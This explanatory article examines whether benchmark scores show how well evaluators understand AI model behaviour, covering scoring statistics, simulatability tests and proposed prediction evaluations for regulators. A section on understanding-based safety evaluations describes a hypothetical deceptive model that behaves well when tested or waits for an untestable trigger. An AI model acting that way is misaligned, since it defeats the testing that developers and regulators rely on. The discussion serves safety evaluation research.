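# Whether fixed AI benchmark scores reflect evaluators' understanding of model behaviour

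## What does a benchmark score say about a model, and what does it leave out?

An AI benchmark is a test that researchers use to compare AI models. It consists of a set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for marking the answers. In a fixed benchmark, both stay the same for every model. The score is usually the share of items that a model gets right. Evaluators are the people who run these tests or use the results to judge a model, such as developers, auditors, regulators and companies choosing a product. Most of them want to know how the model will behave on inputs outside the test.

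Benchmarking is older than language models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which needed a way to check progress after funding AI research that had repeatedly fallen short of its promises. In the late 1980s, DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework, which combines a concrete problem, public data for building systems, and a separate set of unseen examples for scoring them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, notes that regulators will also use benchmark results to help decide which general-purpose models count as carrying systemic risk under the EU AI Act.

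### From a set of questions to one number

A benchmark's builders choose something to measure, such as knowledge of school science, and write or collect items that require it. Whoever runs the benchmark must then decide how to word the prompt, how many attempts to allow per item, how to mark the answers and how to combine the marks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, calls the full set of these procedures the evaluation protocol in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside testers.

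Answers are hard to mark automatically because a model can word a correct answer in many different ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a widely used program for running benchmarks, call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). Many benchmark builders avoid it by offering a fixed list of answers, as in a multiple-choice exam. Others have a second model grade free text, or pay people to do it.

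What remains is an average. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score on n items is

score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n.

Combining a model's results into a single score involves choices. An evaluator who gives the model several attempts per item can average over them, which measures typical performance, or credit the item if any attempt succeeds, which measures something closer to the best the model can do. Biderman and colleagues report that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, averaging over questions and averaging over subjects give results several percentage points apart.

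The score is useful for comparing models. Two laboratories that follow the same protocol can rank their models by exchanging only their scores, and one laboratory can repeat the test on each new version. Running a benchmark also takes few resources. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, recommends automated benchmarks for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that they cannot meet every purpose. Rankings tend to be more stable than the scores behind them. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite work by Recht and colleagues, who in 2019 rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with new pictures. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same.

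Comparisons between language models' scores depend heavily on everyone running the test the same way. Biderman and colleagues tried two common prompt styles on ARC-Challenge, a set of school-science questions. Mistral-7B beat Llama-2-7B by about 7 points when the evaluator checked which answer text the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and by about 30 points when the prompt listed lettered options and the model picked a letter.

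### Eighty out of a hundred

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 science questions correctly. If the questions were drawn at random from a large pool, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The model's success rate over the whole pool probably lies between about 72% and 88% (the 95% interval). A score of 84 from another model would be weak evidence that the other model is better.

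The calculation is valid only under certain conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three that together suffice: the items must be independent of the model (so the developers cannot have trained on them), they must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. The interval also leaves out the chance that the same model gives different answers on a second run, which Biderman and colleagues treat as a separate source of variation. They reprint two charts of the same models on GPQA, a science test, one from single runs and one with intervals from ten runs. A reader would draw very different conclusions from the two charts about which model leads. Better statistical methods help. In its report AI 800-3, NIST fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks, which gave tighter estimates of uncertainty and an estimate of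 how hard each item is.

Even if an evaluator knows that a model's success rate on a 100-item benchmark is exactly 80%, the score doesn't show which 20 items the model failed. There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20 failures, and all of them give the same score.

Some of those patterns are easy to learn from. Suppose 20 of the 100 items concern organic chemistry and one model fails exactly those, while another has a one-in-five chance of failing any item, whatever the topic. An evaluator then predicts whether each model will answer each question in a new batch correctly. The table gives the share of correct predictions, assuming each pattern carries over to the new questions.

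| What the evaluator knows, and what comes next | Model that fails organic chemistry | Model that fails at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score; new questions in the same mix of topics | 80% | 80% |
| The score and the result on every item; same mix | 100% | 80% |
| The score; new questions all on organic chemistry | 0% | 80% |

An evaluator who has only the score does best by predicting success every time, which works equally well for both models as long as the mix of topics stays the same. The individual results show that the first model fails at chemistry, so an evaluator who sees them can predict its successes and failures almost perfectly. Some uncertainty remains because 20 failures out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate in chemistry of up to about 14%. For the second model, the individual results don't improve predictions, because its failures have no pattern. An evaluator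 who knows that it succeeds four times in five, but can't say which four, already knows all there is to know about its successes and failures. The same score can therefore go with an almost complete understanding of one model and a dangerous ignorance of another. This ignorance does harm in the last row, where a chemistry teacher who adopts the first model because it scored 80% will find it wrong every time.

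A model that seems to fail at random might fail the same 20 scattered items on every run, or a different 20 each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes its main criticism of accuracy figures that they don't distinguish these cases. Only failures that recur on the same items can be mapped and worked around, and identifying them requires repeated runs of the same task. The researchers used five such runs when they tested 14 models as agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), in over 500 benchmark runs altogether. They call their findings preliminary, with few benchmarks behind them, but the distinction between the two kinds of failure doesn't depend on those findings.

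Most real models presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Evaluators can often find out where, because a test run produces a result for every item before the results are averaged. *Best Practice* advises testers to keep full logs for this reason, among others, and describes summary statistics as "insufficient on their own". Breaking the total down by subject is an easy first step, and *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) does so because a single total can obscure differences between content areas.

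### The score, the ability and the evaluator's picture

A benchmark score describes answers a model has already given. The test-makers hoped to use it to measure an ability, such as scientific reasoning. An evaluator's mental model is their working idea of what the system can do, where it fails and why. A problem with one of these three doesn't imply a problem with the others.

Most criticism of benchmarks is about inferring an ability from a score. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim *construct validity*, and have studied it for a century in intelligence and school testing. Anka Reuel used the benchmark GPQA as an example in her talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, given soon after Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4.5. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Anthropic reported a score of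 87% as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. From the same score, one reader might infer that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework. Reuel doubted Anthropic's claim too, because a model can pick an option without reasoning and three sciences are a narrow base. Flawed questions and wrong answer keys weaken the inference further. Statisticians have begun to test how far benchmarks measure the abilities in their titles.

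Suppose all of those problems were fixed, so that the 100 science items represented school science perfectly, no developer had trained on them and the answer key was right. The evaluator would then have learned something useful, that the model knows about four-fifths of school science. They still would not know which fifth is missing, whether the model admits ignorance or invents an answer when asked about that fifth, or whether it drops a correct answer when a pupil objects. The test was not designed to measure these things, so they would remain unknown however valid it was.

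Investigating a score that badly misrepresents an ability can also give an evaluator a good understanding of the model. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, does about as well as guessing on ARC-Challenge and MMLU when the prompt lists lettered options. Biderman and colleagues read the model's output and found that it was failing to follow the answer format, so these scores greatly understate what it knows. On ARC-Easy, an easier set from the same family, it scores 26.5% with lettered options and 72.4% in the other prompt style. An evaluator who knows about the format problem can roughly predict how changing the prompt will affect this model's score, which they couldn't do from either score alone.

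### What it means to understand a model

People who say they understand a model's behaviour may mean that they can predict what it will do with a new input, tell its behaviour from another model's, explain why it does what it does, or know where its competence stops.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models can reach similar leaderboard scores while differing substantially in robustness and in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The leaderboard would not show that these models behave differently in use. The Princeton researchers also point out that an accuracy figure counts an answer in the wrong format and a deleted production database as one failure each.

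Researchers who want to measure understanding of a model mostly test predictions of its behaviour, because the model's next answer shows whether a prediction was right, and no one has to agree beforehand on how the model works. Other senses of understanding also involve prediction. Telling two models apart requires knowing an input on which they would respond differently. An explanation can be checked only if it has consequences for new inputs. Knowing a model's limits means predicting where it will fail and knowing where one's own predictions stop being reliable.

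Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, build prediction into their definition of behaviour. They treat a model M as a function that takes an input and some randomness and returns an output. A "behaviour" B is a rule that takes the same input and states some feature of the output, for instance whether the text will get stuck repeating itself. The worth of the rule is the information it gives about what the model does:

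I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, and H(M | B) is the uncertainty that remains once the evaluator knows the rule. The formula fits the 80-of-100 case if "output" means only right or wrong. An evaluator who knows nothing and treats each item as a coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty per item. Knowing the 80% success rate reduces this to about 0.72 bits. The rule "fails organic chemistry, passes the rest" removes the remaining 0.72 bits for the model with the chemistry problem, but no rule of this kind removes any for the model that fails at random.

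Holtzman and colleagues recognise that prediction alone is too generous a standard. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a second copy of it predicts its outputs perfectly, but running the copy doesn't improve anyone's understanding. They therefore prefer rules that are also short. Their criterion adds the length of a rule to the uncertainty it leaves, with a weight to balance the two, and looks for the smallest sum. The chemistry rule does well on both measures, unlike a list of a million recorded answers.

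### Whether more or better benchmarks would close the gap

Holtzman and colleagues argued in 2023 that high benchmark scores would not mean evaluators understand a model's behaviour, and their version of the argument has strongly influenced later discussion. They imagine a "Newformer", a new kind of model that beats every existing one on nearly every benchmark. Its scores would show that it is better at what people want from it, but not what strategy it uses, how it is likely to fail or what else it can do.

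Holtzman and colleagues argue that benchmark scores are limited both for discovering what a model does and for describing it. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, will summarise an article if the user adds "TL;DR" at the end. They maintain that no set of scores could have revealed this; researchers found it by looking at what the model wrote, and only then built tests around it. They grant that benchmarks may be "perfectly valid", but scores still leave out how a model works, just as performance data on a bicycle would not let anyone reconstruct its gears. A summarising model has to copy unfamiliar names out of the article, for example, but someone who saw only its summarisation score would be unlikely to notice whether it was copying at all. If more benchmarks are added, researchers must also work out how they overlap and what the differences between them mean.

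The argument is strongest against total scores. It is weaker against a full record of items and answers, where someone who looked might well notice a pattern of copying or a gap in organic chemistry. The argument also relies on examples, and the paper does not measure how well anyone predicts a model's behaviour from its scores. A large enough set of results might predict a good deal of untested behaviour even if it explained none of it, and finding out would take experiments. Holtzman and colleagues do not want to abolish benchmarks, which they expect to remain the best means of comparison between laboratories "indefinitely".

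Alongside benchmark scores, they want something closer to open-ended probing, in which the evaluator chooses each new prompt based on the answers so far. Eriksson and colleagues make the same distinction between tests that run without human intervention once the tasks and metrics are set and tests in which people take part as judges or live interrogators. The best-known example of the second kind is red teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The International Network excludes red teaming from its guidance on automated tests, along with tests of how a model tends to behave as opposed to what it can do. It suggests that evaluators may want to combine several kinds of test in layers.

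Biderman and colleagues consider how people use benchmark scores to decide that a model is fit for release or needs a rule written about it. In a paper first posted in 2024 and revised since, they write that the right conclusions about a model's behaviour are "informed by" scores and not "constituted by" them. Those conclusions also require judgement, which they would support with tests in realistic settings and a close reading of the model's errors. As evidence that the field has neglected this, they observe that people who work with language models commonly describe "vibes tests", their impressions of a model after using it for an hour or so, as at least as informative as benchmarks.

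That is good evidence that practitioners are dissatisfied with benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that their impressions of models are accurate. The practitioners were describing how informed they felt, and Biderman and colleagues report no test in which any of them had to predict a model's answer.

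## How can an evaluator's understanding of a model be measured?

Researchers can measure how well someone understands an AI system by asking the person to describe it, or by setting a task that is hard to do well without knowing how the system behaves. Most of these methods come from explainable AI. Researchers in that field try to build systems that give reasons for their decisions, and they needed a way to check whether the reasons helped people.

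### Asking people what they know

The quickest method is a self-rating scale. A person who has used a system, or read an explanation of it, rates their agreement with statements such as "I understand how this system works", and the researcher adds up the ratings. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues present such a scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and define what it measures as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. They also warn that people sometimes overestimate their understanding of complicated systems, so a high rating needs checking by other means.

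Interviews, thinking aloud and drawing give more detail. An interviewer might ask people for the main steps in how the system works and for situations in which it would go wrong. People who think aloud say what is going through their minds while they use the system. In a diagramming task, they draw its parts and the connections between them. The researcher then breaks the transcript or drawing into single claims and counts how many also appear in an expert's account. For example, Hoffman and colleagues break an explanation of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. Someone who mentions three of the six propositions would score 50% on this measure.

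The scoring requires an expert account for comparison. Engineers can supply one for cruise control, but nobody has a complete account of how a new language model behaves. A researcher could therefore only compare one person's understanding with another's, and both might be wrong in the same way. Interviews also depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, and transcripts take a long time to analyse.

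Different methods don't always give results that agree. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were not better at predicting it, and a 1984 study by Berry and Broadbent in which people ran a simulated factory process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, found that researchers chose methods based more on the type of system and the customs of their research community than on any theory of what a mental model is.

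Interviews can reveal a false belief that no tester thought of, which is an advantage over tests. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files on the project's "ignore" list, which tells version-control software what to skip. The agent can read them, so the programmer may unknowingly send confidential data to another company. A prediction test would reveal this belief only if its designer had included such a file.

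### Predicting what the model will answer

In forward prediction, also called forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. The score is the share of correct predictions. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a typical design. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without being able to look back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations of the outputs and repeated the predictions for the same new inputs. In this design, any improvement counts as an effect of the explanations, though a second look at the examples might help by itself.

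A more serious problem is that people can predict a good model's answers by knowing the right answers. If a model gets 90% of a chemistry test right, a chemist who has never used it can predict 90% of its answers by assuming it is always correct. This accuracy reflects knowledge of chemistry, and perhaps of the model's general level, but not of where the model fails.

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to predict a model's outputs, because human studies are expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that these predictors can score well without having seen any of the model's outputs. In the study, they predicted how a text classifier would label a passage, for example whether it would label a biography as that of a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. Half the test items were ones the classifier got wrong, so a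 predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the labels, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. They were most likely solving the task themselves and making some of the same mistakes. Explicitly telling them to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

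Poché and colleagues recommend testing mainly on items the model gets wrong, since predicting these requires knowing something specific to the model. They also warn about the earlier remedy of replacing label names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" to stop predictors from solving the task directly, because explanations could then score well just by revealing which class was which. A dummy explanation that did only this beat every real explanation method they tried.

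Forward prediction is hardest to use with free text, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) suggests predicting a feature of the output instead, such as whether a summary of an article about the opening of the 2024 Olympics will mention the ceremony. A safety evaluator could predict whether the model will refuse, or whether it will invent a source. Someone must still judge whether the feature is present, and that is hard to automate.

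An evaluator can also predict a model's total score. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kelly and colleagues in which people estimated an AI's accuracy on rounds of 12 trivia questions and earned more for closer estimates. This is a much weaker test than predicting each answer, because a total can be predicted without any insight into the model. For example, a statistical method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones, typically to within about 8%.

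Han and colleagues preferred to measure understanding by how people use it. They gave 45 participants French speech with a machine translation into English. For each sentence, participants could keep the translation or replace it with a professional one, and a question-answering program then used the resulting passage to answer a question. A correct answer earned participants up to 12 points, less a deduction for every sentence replaced, and a wrong answer caused by an error they had missed lost them six. Participants did best by replacing only the sentence with the damaging error. This task resembles real use of a translation system more closely than a quiz does, but the score also depends on the participant's French. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent participants may have done well from the start without fully understanding the system, presumably because they could hear the mistakes.

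### Predicting what happens when the question changes

Counterfactual simulatability is how well someone who has seen a model's answer, usually with its explanation, can predict its answer to a changed version of the question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to explanations in ordinary language. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

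For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had a language model write related questions. Three paid annotators, who had passed a qualifying exam, worked out what the explanation implied for each question, or marked it "unsimulatable" if the explanation implied nothing. The main score, precision, is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered as the annotators expected. If an explanation bears on six of ten questions and the model answers five of those six as expected, its precision is 5/6, or 83%. A second score, generality, measures how varied the remaining questions are, because a reader doesn't learn much from an explanation that only covers near-copies of the original question.

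Annotators often disagreed about what an explanation implied. Suppose a model explains that monkeys don't outlive humans by giving their average lifespans. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict whether the model would say turtles can outlive sharks. Others disagreed because the explanation mentioned neither animal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators reached about 0.50 on yes-or-no factual questions and 0.27 on a task about which of two replies people prefer.

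To reduce the disagreement, Chen and colleagues told annotators to judge what the explanation logically implied, and to use ordinary human knowledge for anything it left out. That instruction makes sense for testing explanations, but it excludes much of what an experienced evaluator knows. Someone who had noticed that GPT-4 often contradicts itself about food would still have to predict consistent answers. A test of the evaluator would have to drop the instruction.

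Another difficulty is that a person might have predicted the new answer without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) handles this by having the predictor make two predictions, one before seeing the explanation and one after. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

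If a predictor's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because the predictor has closed 9 of the 30 percentage points between its original accuracy and 100%. One study that used language models as predictors found gains of 11% to 37% for 18 models on yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models, before any special training, did not help five predictor models. It suggests that the different tasks may explain the different results.

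The choice of changed questions can affect the result. Mayne and colleagues used real profiles that differed from the original in at most two details. They argue that changing only one detail at a time misses how details interact, while a question too far from the original tests something else. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a person has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

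All of these gains are in predictions made by language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes experiments with both human users and language-model judges.

Some researchers use "counterfactual simulation" for a different task. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a person changes one attribute of the input and succeeds if the system's prediction changes. This requires some knowledge of where the system's decision would switch. If the change can be any size, though, a person might succeed by making a very large one, so the score should probably take size into account.

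### Recognising which model wrote what

An evaluator who understands two models should be able to tell them apart. In a matching test, the evaluator gets a description or earlier samples of each model and decides which model wrote each unlabelled answer, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time on average.

Unfortunately, it is often possible to identify which model wrote a text from its style alone. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that does this with high accuracy, which drops only slightly when the words are shuffled. Shuffled text no longer contains an argument or a solution, so the classifier must be relying mainly on word choice. *VibeCheck* (2024) used only a ready-made list of traits, such as humour and formality, to match answers to the right model 72% of the time when comparing Llama-3 with GPT and Claude models. Accuracy was 75% for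 writing tasks and 66% for science and mathematics.

Paraphrasing the answers removes much of their style, but a person can still guess which model wrote them by assigning the better answers to the model with the higher benchmark score. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) includes a baseline that does this, and it was right 61% to 72% of the time on seven school and college subjects. Only accuracy above that level is evidence that the person knows something about the models beyond their scores.

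### Scoring predictions against the benchmark score

All of these tests need a comparison with what someone could have predicted from much less information. This comparison is easiest when evaluators give probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking for a confidence rating and a reason with every prediction.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade probabilities. For each item, take the difference between the stated probability p that the model will pass and the outcome z, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Square the differences and average them:

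Brier score = [(p₁ − z₁)² + … + (pₙ − zₙ)²] / n.

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. An evaluator who always states 50% scores 0.25. Evaluators get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, so one who wants to score well has no reason to exaggerate.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 90% chance of passing each of ten items, and it passes six. Each pass adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Someone who knows only that the model passes 60% of such items, and states 60% for each, scores (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. An evaluator's item-level understanding is measured by how far their Brier score falls below this score-only baseline.

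| Evaluator's predictions for the ten items | Brier score | Gain over the score-only baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% for every item | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| 60% for every item (the baseline) | 0.24 | 0 |
| 80% for six items, of which five pass, and 30% for four items, of which one passes | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 100% for the six passes, 0% for the four failures | 0 | 0.24 |

The evaluator in the third row makes two bad mistakes but knows something about which items are hard for this model. The evaluator in the first row would have done better using the benchmark score alone.

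However, an evaluator with a negative gain may still know which items the model is more likely to pass. For example, she might give 95% to each of the six items that the model passes and 85% to each of the four that it fails. She ranks every passed item above every failed one, but she expects far too many passes overall, and her Brier score is 0.29. If an evaluator gives every item the same probability p and the true pass rate is q, her Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². In the first row of the table this comes to 0.24 + 0.09, where the 0.09 is the penalty for misjudging the overall pass rate. A test of item-level understanding should therefore give every evaluator the benchmark score at the start, so that differences in their results mainly reflect what they know about the items.

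The baseline has to use the model's score on earlier items, because no one knows the score on the held-out test (the items kept back until the evaluator has recorded her predictions). If the model passed 80% of the earlier items and only 60% of the new ones, the baseline's Brier score would be 0.24 + 0.04, or 0.28.

Ten items are far too few for a real test. The evaluator in the third row has a gain of 0.08 with a standard error of about 0.07, so she could easily have been lucky. If her predictions stayed equally good, she would need about 115 items to bring the standard error down to 0.02.

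### How well could anyone have done?

A small gain over the baseline might mean the evaluator knows little about the model, or that the model's results vary too much from run to run for anyone to predict them. The noise ceiling is the best score a perfect predictor could reach given this variation. For Brier scores, where lower is better, it is the lowest achievable score.

A perfect predictor would know the probability qᵢ that the model passes item i on any one run, but not how that particular run will turn out. Her expected Brier score is the average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) over the items. Here are three models that all pass 60% of ten items on average:

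- One always passes the same six items and always fails the other four. A perfect predictor scores 0, so the largest possible gain over the baseline is 0.24.
- One has a 60% chance of passing any item. A perfect predictor scores 0.24, the same as the baseline, so the largest possible gain is 0.
- One passes six of the items 90% of the time and the other four 15% of the time. A perfect predictor scores 0.105, so the largest possible gain is 0.135.

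Suppose an evaluator has a Brier score of 0.16 on each of the first and third models, averaged over many runs. Her gain is 0.08 on both, which is about 33% of the achievable gain on the first model and 59% on the third. If she had no gain on the second model, she might be completely ignorant of it or understand it perfectly. A low gain is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the maximum achievable gain.

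Estimating the ceiling requires repeated runs, but two per item are enough for a rough figure. Two independent runs disagree on an item with probability 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), so half the overall disagreement rate estimates the lowest achievable Brier score. For the third model, two runs would disagree on about 21% of items, which gives an estimate of 0.105. The normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues use does not correct for this ceiling. They collected one output per question, and their formula treats 100% accuracy as achievable. To the extent that the models' answers vary between runs, the formula understates how much of the possible improvement came from the explanations.

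### Prediction as a safety test

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that safety standards should test how well developers understand their models, in addition to testing how the models behave. He worried that a deceptive model might behave well whenever someone was testing it. Catching it would mean outwitting a capable opponent, which could be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive. He wanted developers to show that they knew what sort of model they had produced and why, with stricter requirements for more capable models. The standard would accept any method of gaining this understanding, because the best methods might change.

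Hubinger didn't know how a developer could demonstrate such understanding. One option he listed was to have developers predict how a model would behave in situations unlike those already tested, but he doubted this would work. A developer could train a similar model, watch what it did, and learn to predict the original's behaviour without understanding it any better. Skill at predicting ordinary behaviour also might not carry over to dangerous cases, some of which are impossible to test. For instance, a deceptive model could wait for a signal that no tester can produce.

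In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan turns the idea into a procedure called a prediction evaluation. He credits Hubinger's post with briefly discussing the idea. An evaluator receives the results of some initial tests on a model, predicts the results of further tests without running them, and is graded once someone has run them. Poor predictions would suggest that the evaluator also can't predict how the model will behave in the real world.

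Chan's main example is a regulator that must approve high-risk models before their release, under a licensing system that he presents as hypothetical:

1. The developer submits the model and its own test results. The regulator uses these to build new tests of the same kind of task, perhaps with more varied inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they can't run the new tests on the model.
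3. The regulator gives them a detailed description of each test.
4. For each one, they record a "yes" or "no" prediction of whether the model will succeed.
5. The regulator or the developer runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions. If the developer runs them, the regulator needs some assurance that it hasn't adjusted the results to fit.

If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, the regulator has reason to be more cautious. It could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the predictions improve.

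The new tests have to differ from the initial ones in ways that matter after release. Chan suggests varying the inputs, the model's tools, such as web search, or the task itself. For example, a developer that has tested whether a model can help make some chemical weapons would have to predict the results for others. The regulator can also restrict what the developer knows, by describing the tests only in outline or supplying fewer initial results, and can limit the developer's time, computing power and access to the model while it makes predictions. Chan warns against making the limits so strict that no one could predict the results of even a well-understood model.

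In grading this example, Chan takes chance to be about 50% on yes-or-no questions, which is true only if the model succeeds at about half the tests. If a model fails 90 of 100 dangerous tasks, a developer who answers "no" every time is right 90% of the time but misses all ten tasks the model can do. Comparing the developer with the score-only baseline would reveal this. Chan also suggests a comparison with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. This helps, but the group is easier to beat than the baseline because it doesn't have the initial test results.

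Limits on computing power would partly answer Hubinger's objection, since they would stop the developer from training a similar model during the test. But the developer may not need to train one, because it probably has an earlier version of the same model whose behaviour it knows well. A regulator could guard against this by adding another baseline, which predicts that the new model will pass and fail the same tests as the old one.

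Hubinger's objection about rare dangerous cases is much harder to answer. In comments under the post, he argued that a test of understanding should concern the worst case, whereas the Brier score is an average. An evaluator who is certain that a model will behave harmlessly on all of 1,000 tests, and is wrong about one, has a Brier score of 0.001. That is close to the perfect score of 0, even if the one failure was a disaster. Good average predictions are evidence about ordinary use, but they give little assurance that a model won't do harm when it gets an unusual opportunity.

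### Whether testing the testers is worth the trouble

Chan is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth running. A developer who doubts that its test results will hold in the real world could run more tests instead. If those also came out well, the developer might be justified in thinking the model safe, even if some results had been surprising.

This is a good argument against an elaborate procedure in a monitored room, but a much weaker one against writing down predictions before tests that the developer was going to run anyway, which takes very little work. The predictions also add information that the results don't contain. Suppose two developers each run 200 further tests, and both models pass 190. One developer had predicted nearly every result, and the other had expected about 120 passes. The second developer's model may be just as safe, but the developer was badly wrong about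 it and has less reason to trust its expectations about situations it didn't test.

Chan also worries that accuracy may hardly vary between the people making predictions, or between the models they are predicting. It would be useful to learn that nobody can predict test results well, but there would then be little point in testing each developer. The noise ceiling would help in interpreting such a result. If everyone is close to the baseline and the ceiling is far above it, the models have patterns that nobody has found. If the ceiling is also close to the baseline, the tests were too random for anyone to predict and the regulator should choose others. Detecting small differences between developers would also require very large tests. With a standard error of 0.02, a gain of 0.03 is not reliably different from a gain of 0.01.

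The grading could also encourage developers to overstate risk. Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to penalise underestimates more heavily. If it multiplied the squared error by four whenever the model succeeded at a dangerous task, a developer who believed the chance of success was 20% would minimise its expected penalty by reporting 50%. In general, with a multiplier k and a believed probability p, the best report is kp / (kp + 1 − p). The developer could therefore improve its grade without learning anything more about its model.

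Chan replies that the regulator could grade the reasoning behind each prediction, so that a high estimate with vague support scores lower than the same estimate with a good argument. Chan also suggests penalising developers who consistently overestimate across many prediction evaluations. The first approach depends on the regulator's staff being able to recognise good reasoning about a model they know less well than the developer does. The second requires many rounds of testing. A simpler solution might be to grade predictions with the ordinary Brier score and apply the extra caution afterwards, by lowering the estimated risk at which the regulator refuses approval.

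Chan's post proposes a procedure but reports no trial of it. He suggests that developers first try it in private, where a poor result has no regulatory consequences and they have less incentive to cheat. They could vary the time, information and computing power their staff have for making predictions, and see how much each affects accuracy.

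## Do people who feel they understand a model predict it better?

Evaluators could skip the work of recording and checking predictions if their sense of understanding were a good guide to how well they predict. Researchers often measure that sense directly. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, reports that people rated their understanding of an AI system's decisions, and their trust in the system, more highly when the charts they saw came with explanations written by a language model. Those higher ratings are good news only if the same people would also predict the system better. In several experiments, researchers have measured both people's sense of understanding and how well they predict.

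### Confidence rose much more than accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* describes an experiment in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. They saw a question, GPT-4's answer to it, and a changed version of the question. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were about GPT-4's answer to the changed version, guessed that answer, and wrote down their reasoning. They were told to predict GPT-4's answer rather than give their own. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

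With the explanations, mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, more than a quarter of the scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Participants made 100 predictions in each phase for each of seven types of change to the questions.

| How the question changed | Example | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added context | whether an animal is a good pet, now given that it is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
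| Replaced a key term | whether a cheetah could outrun a car, now a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | whether the king of France visited Berlin, now supposing France has a president | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a quantity word | whether all birds fly, now some birds | 82% | 84% |
| Free rewrite by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Free rewrite by Llama-3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Free rewrite by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |

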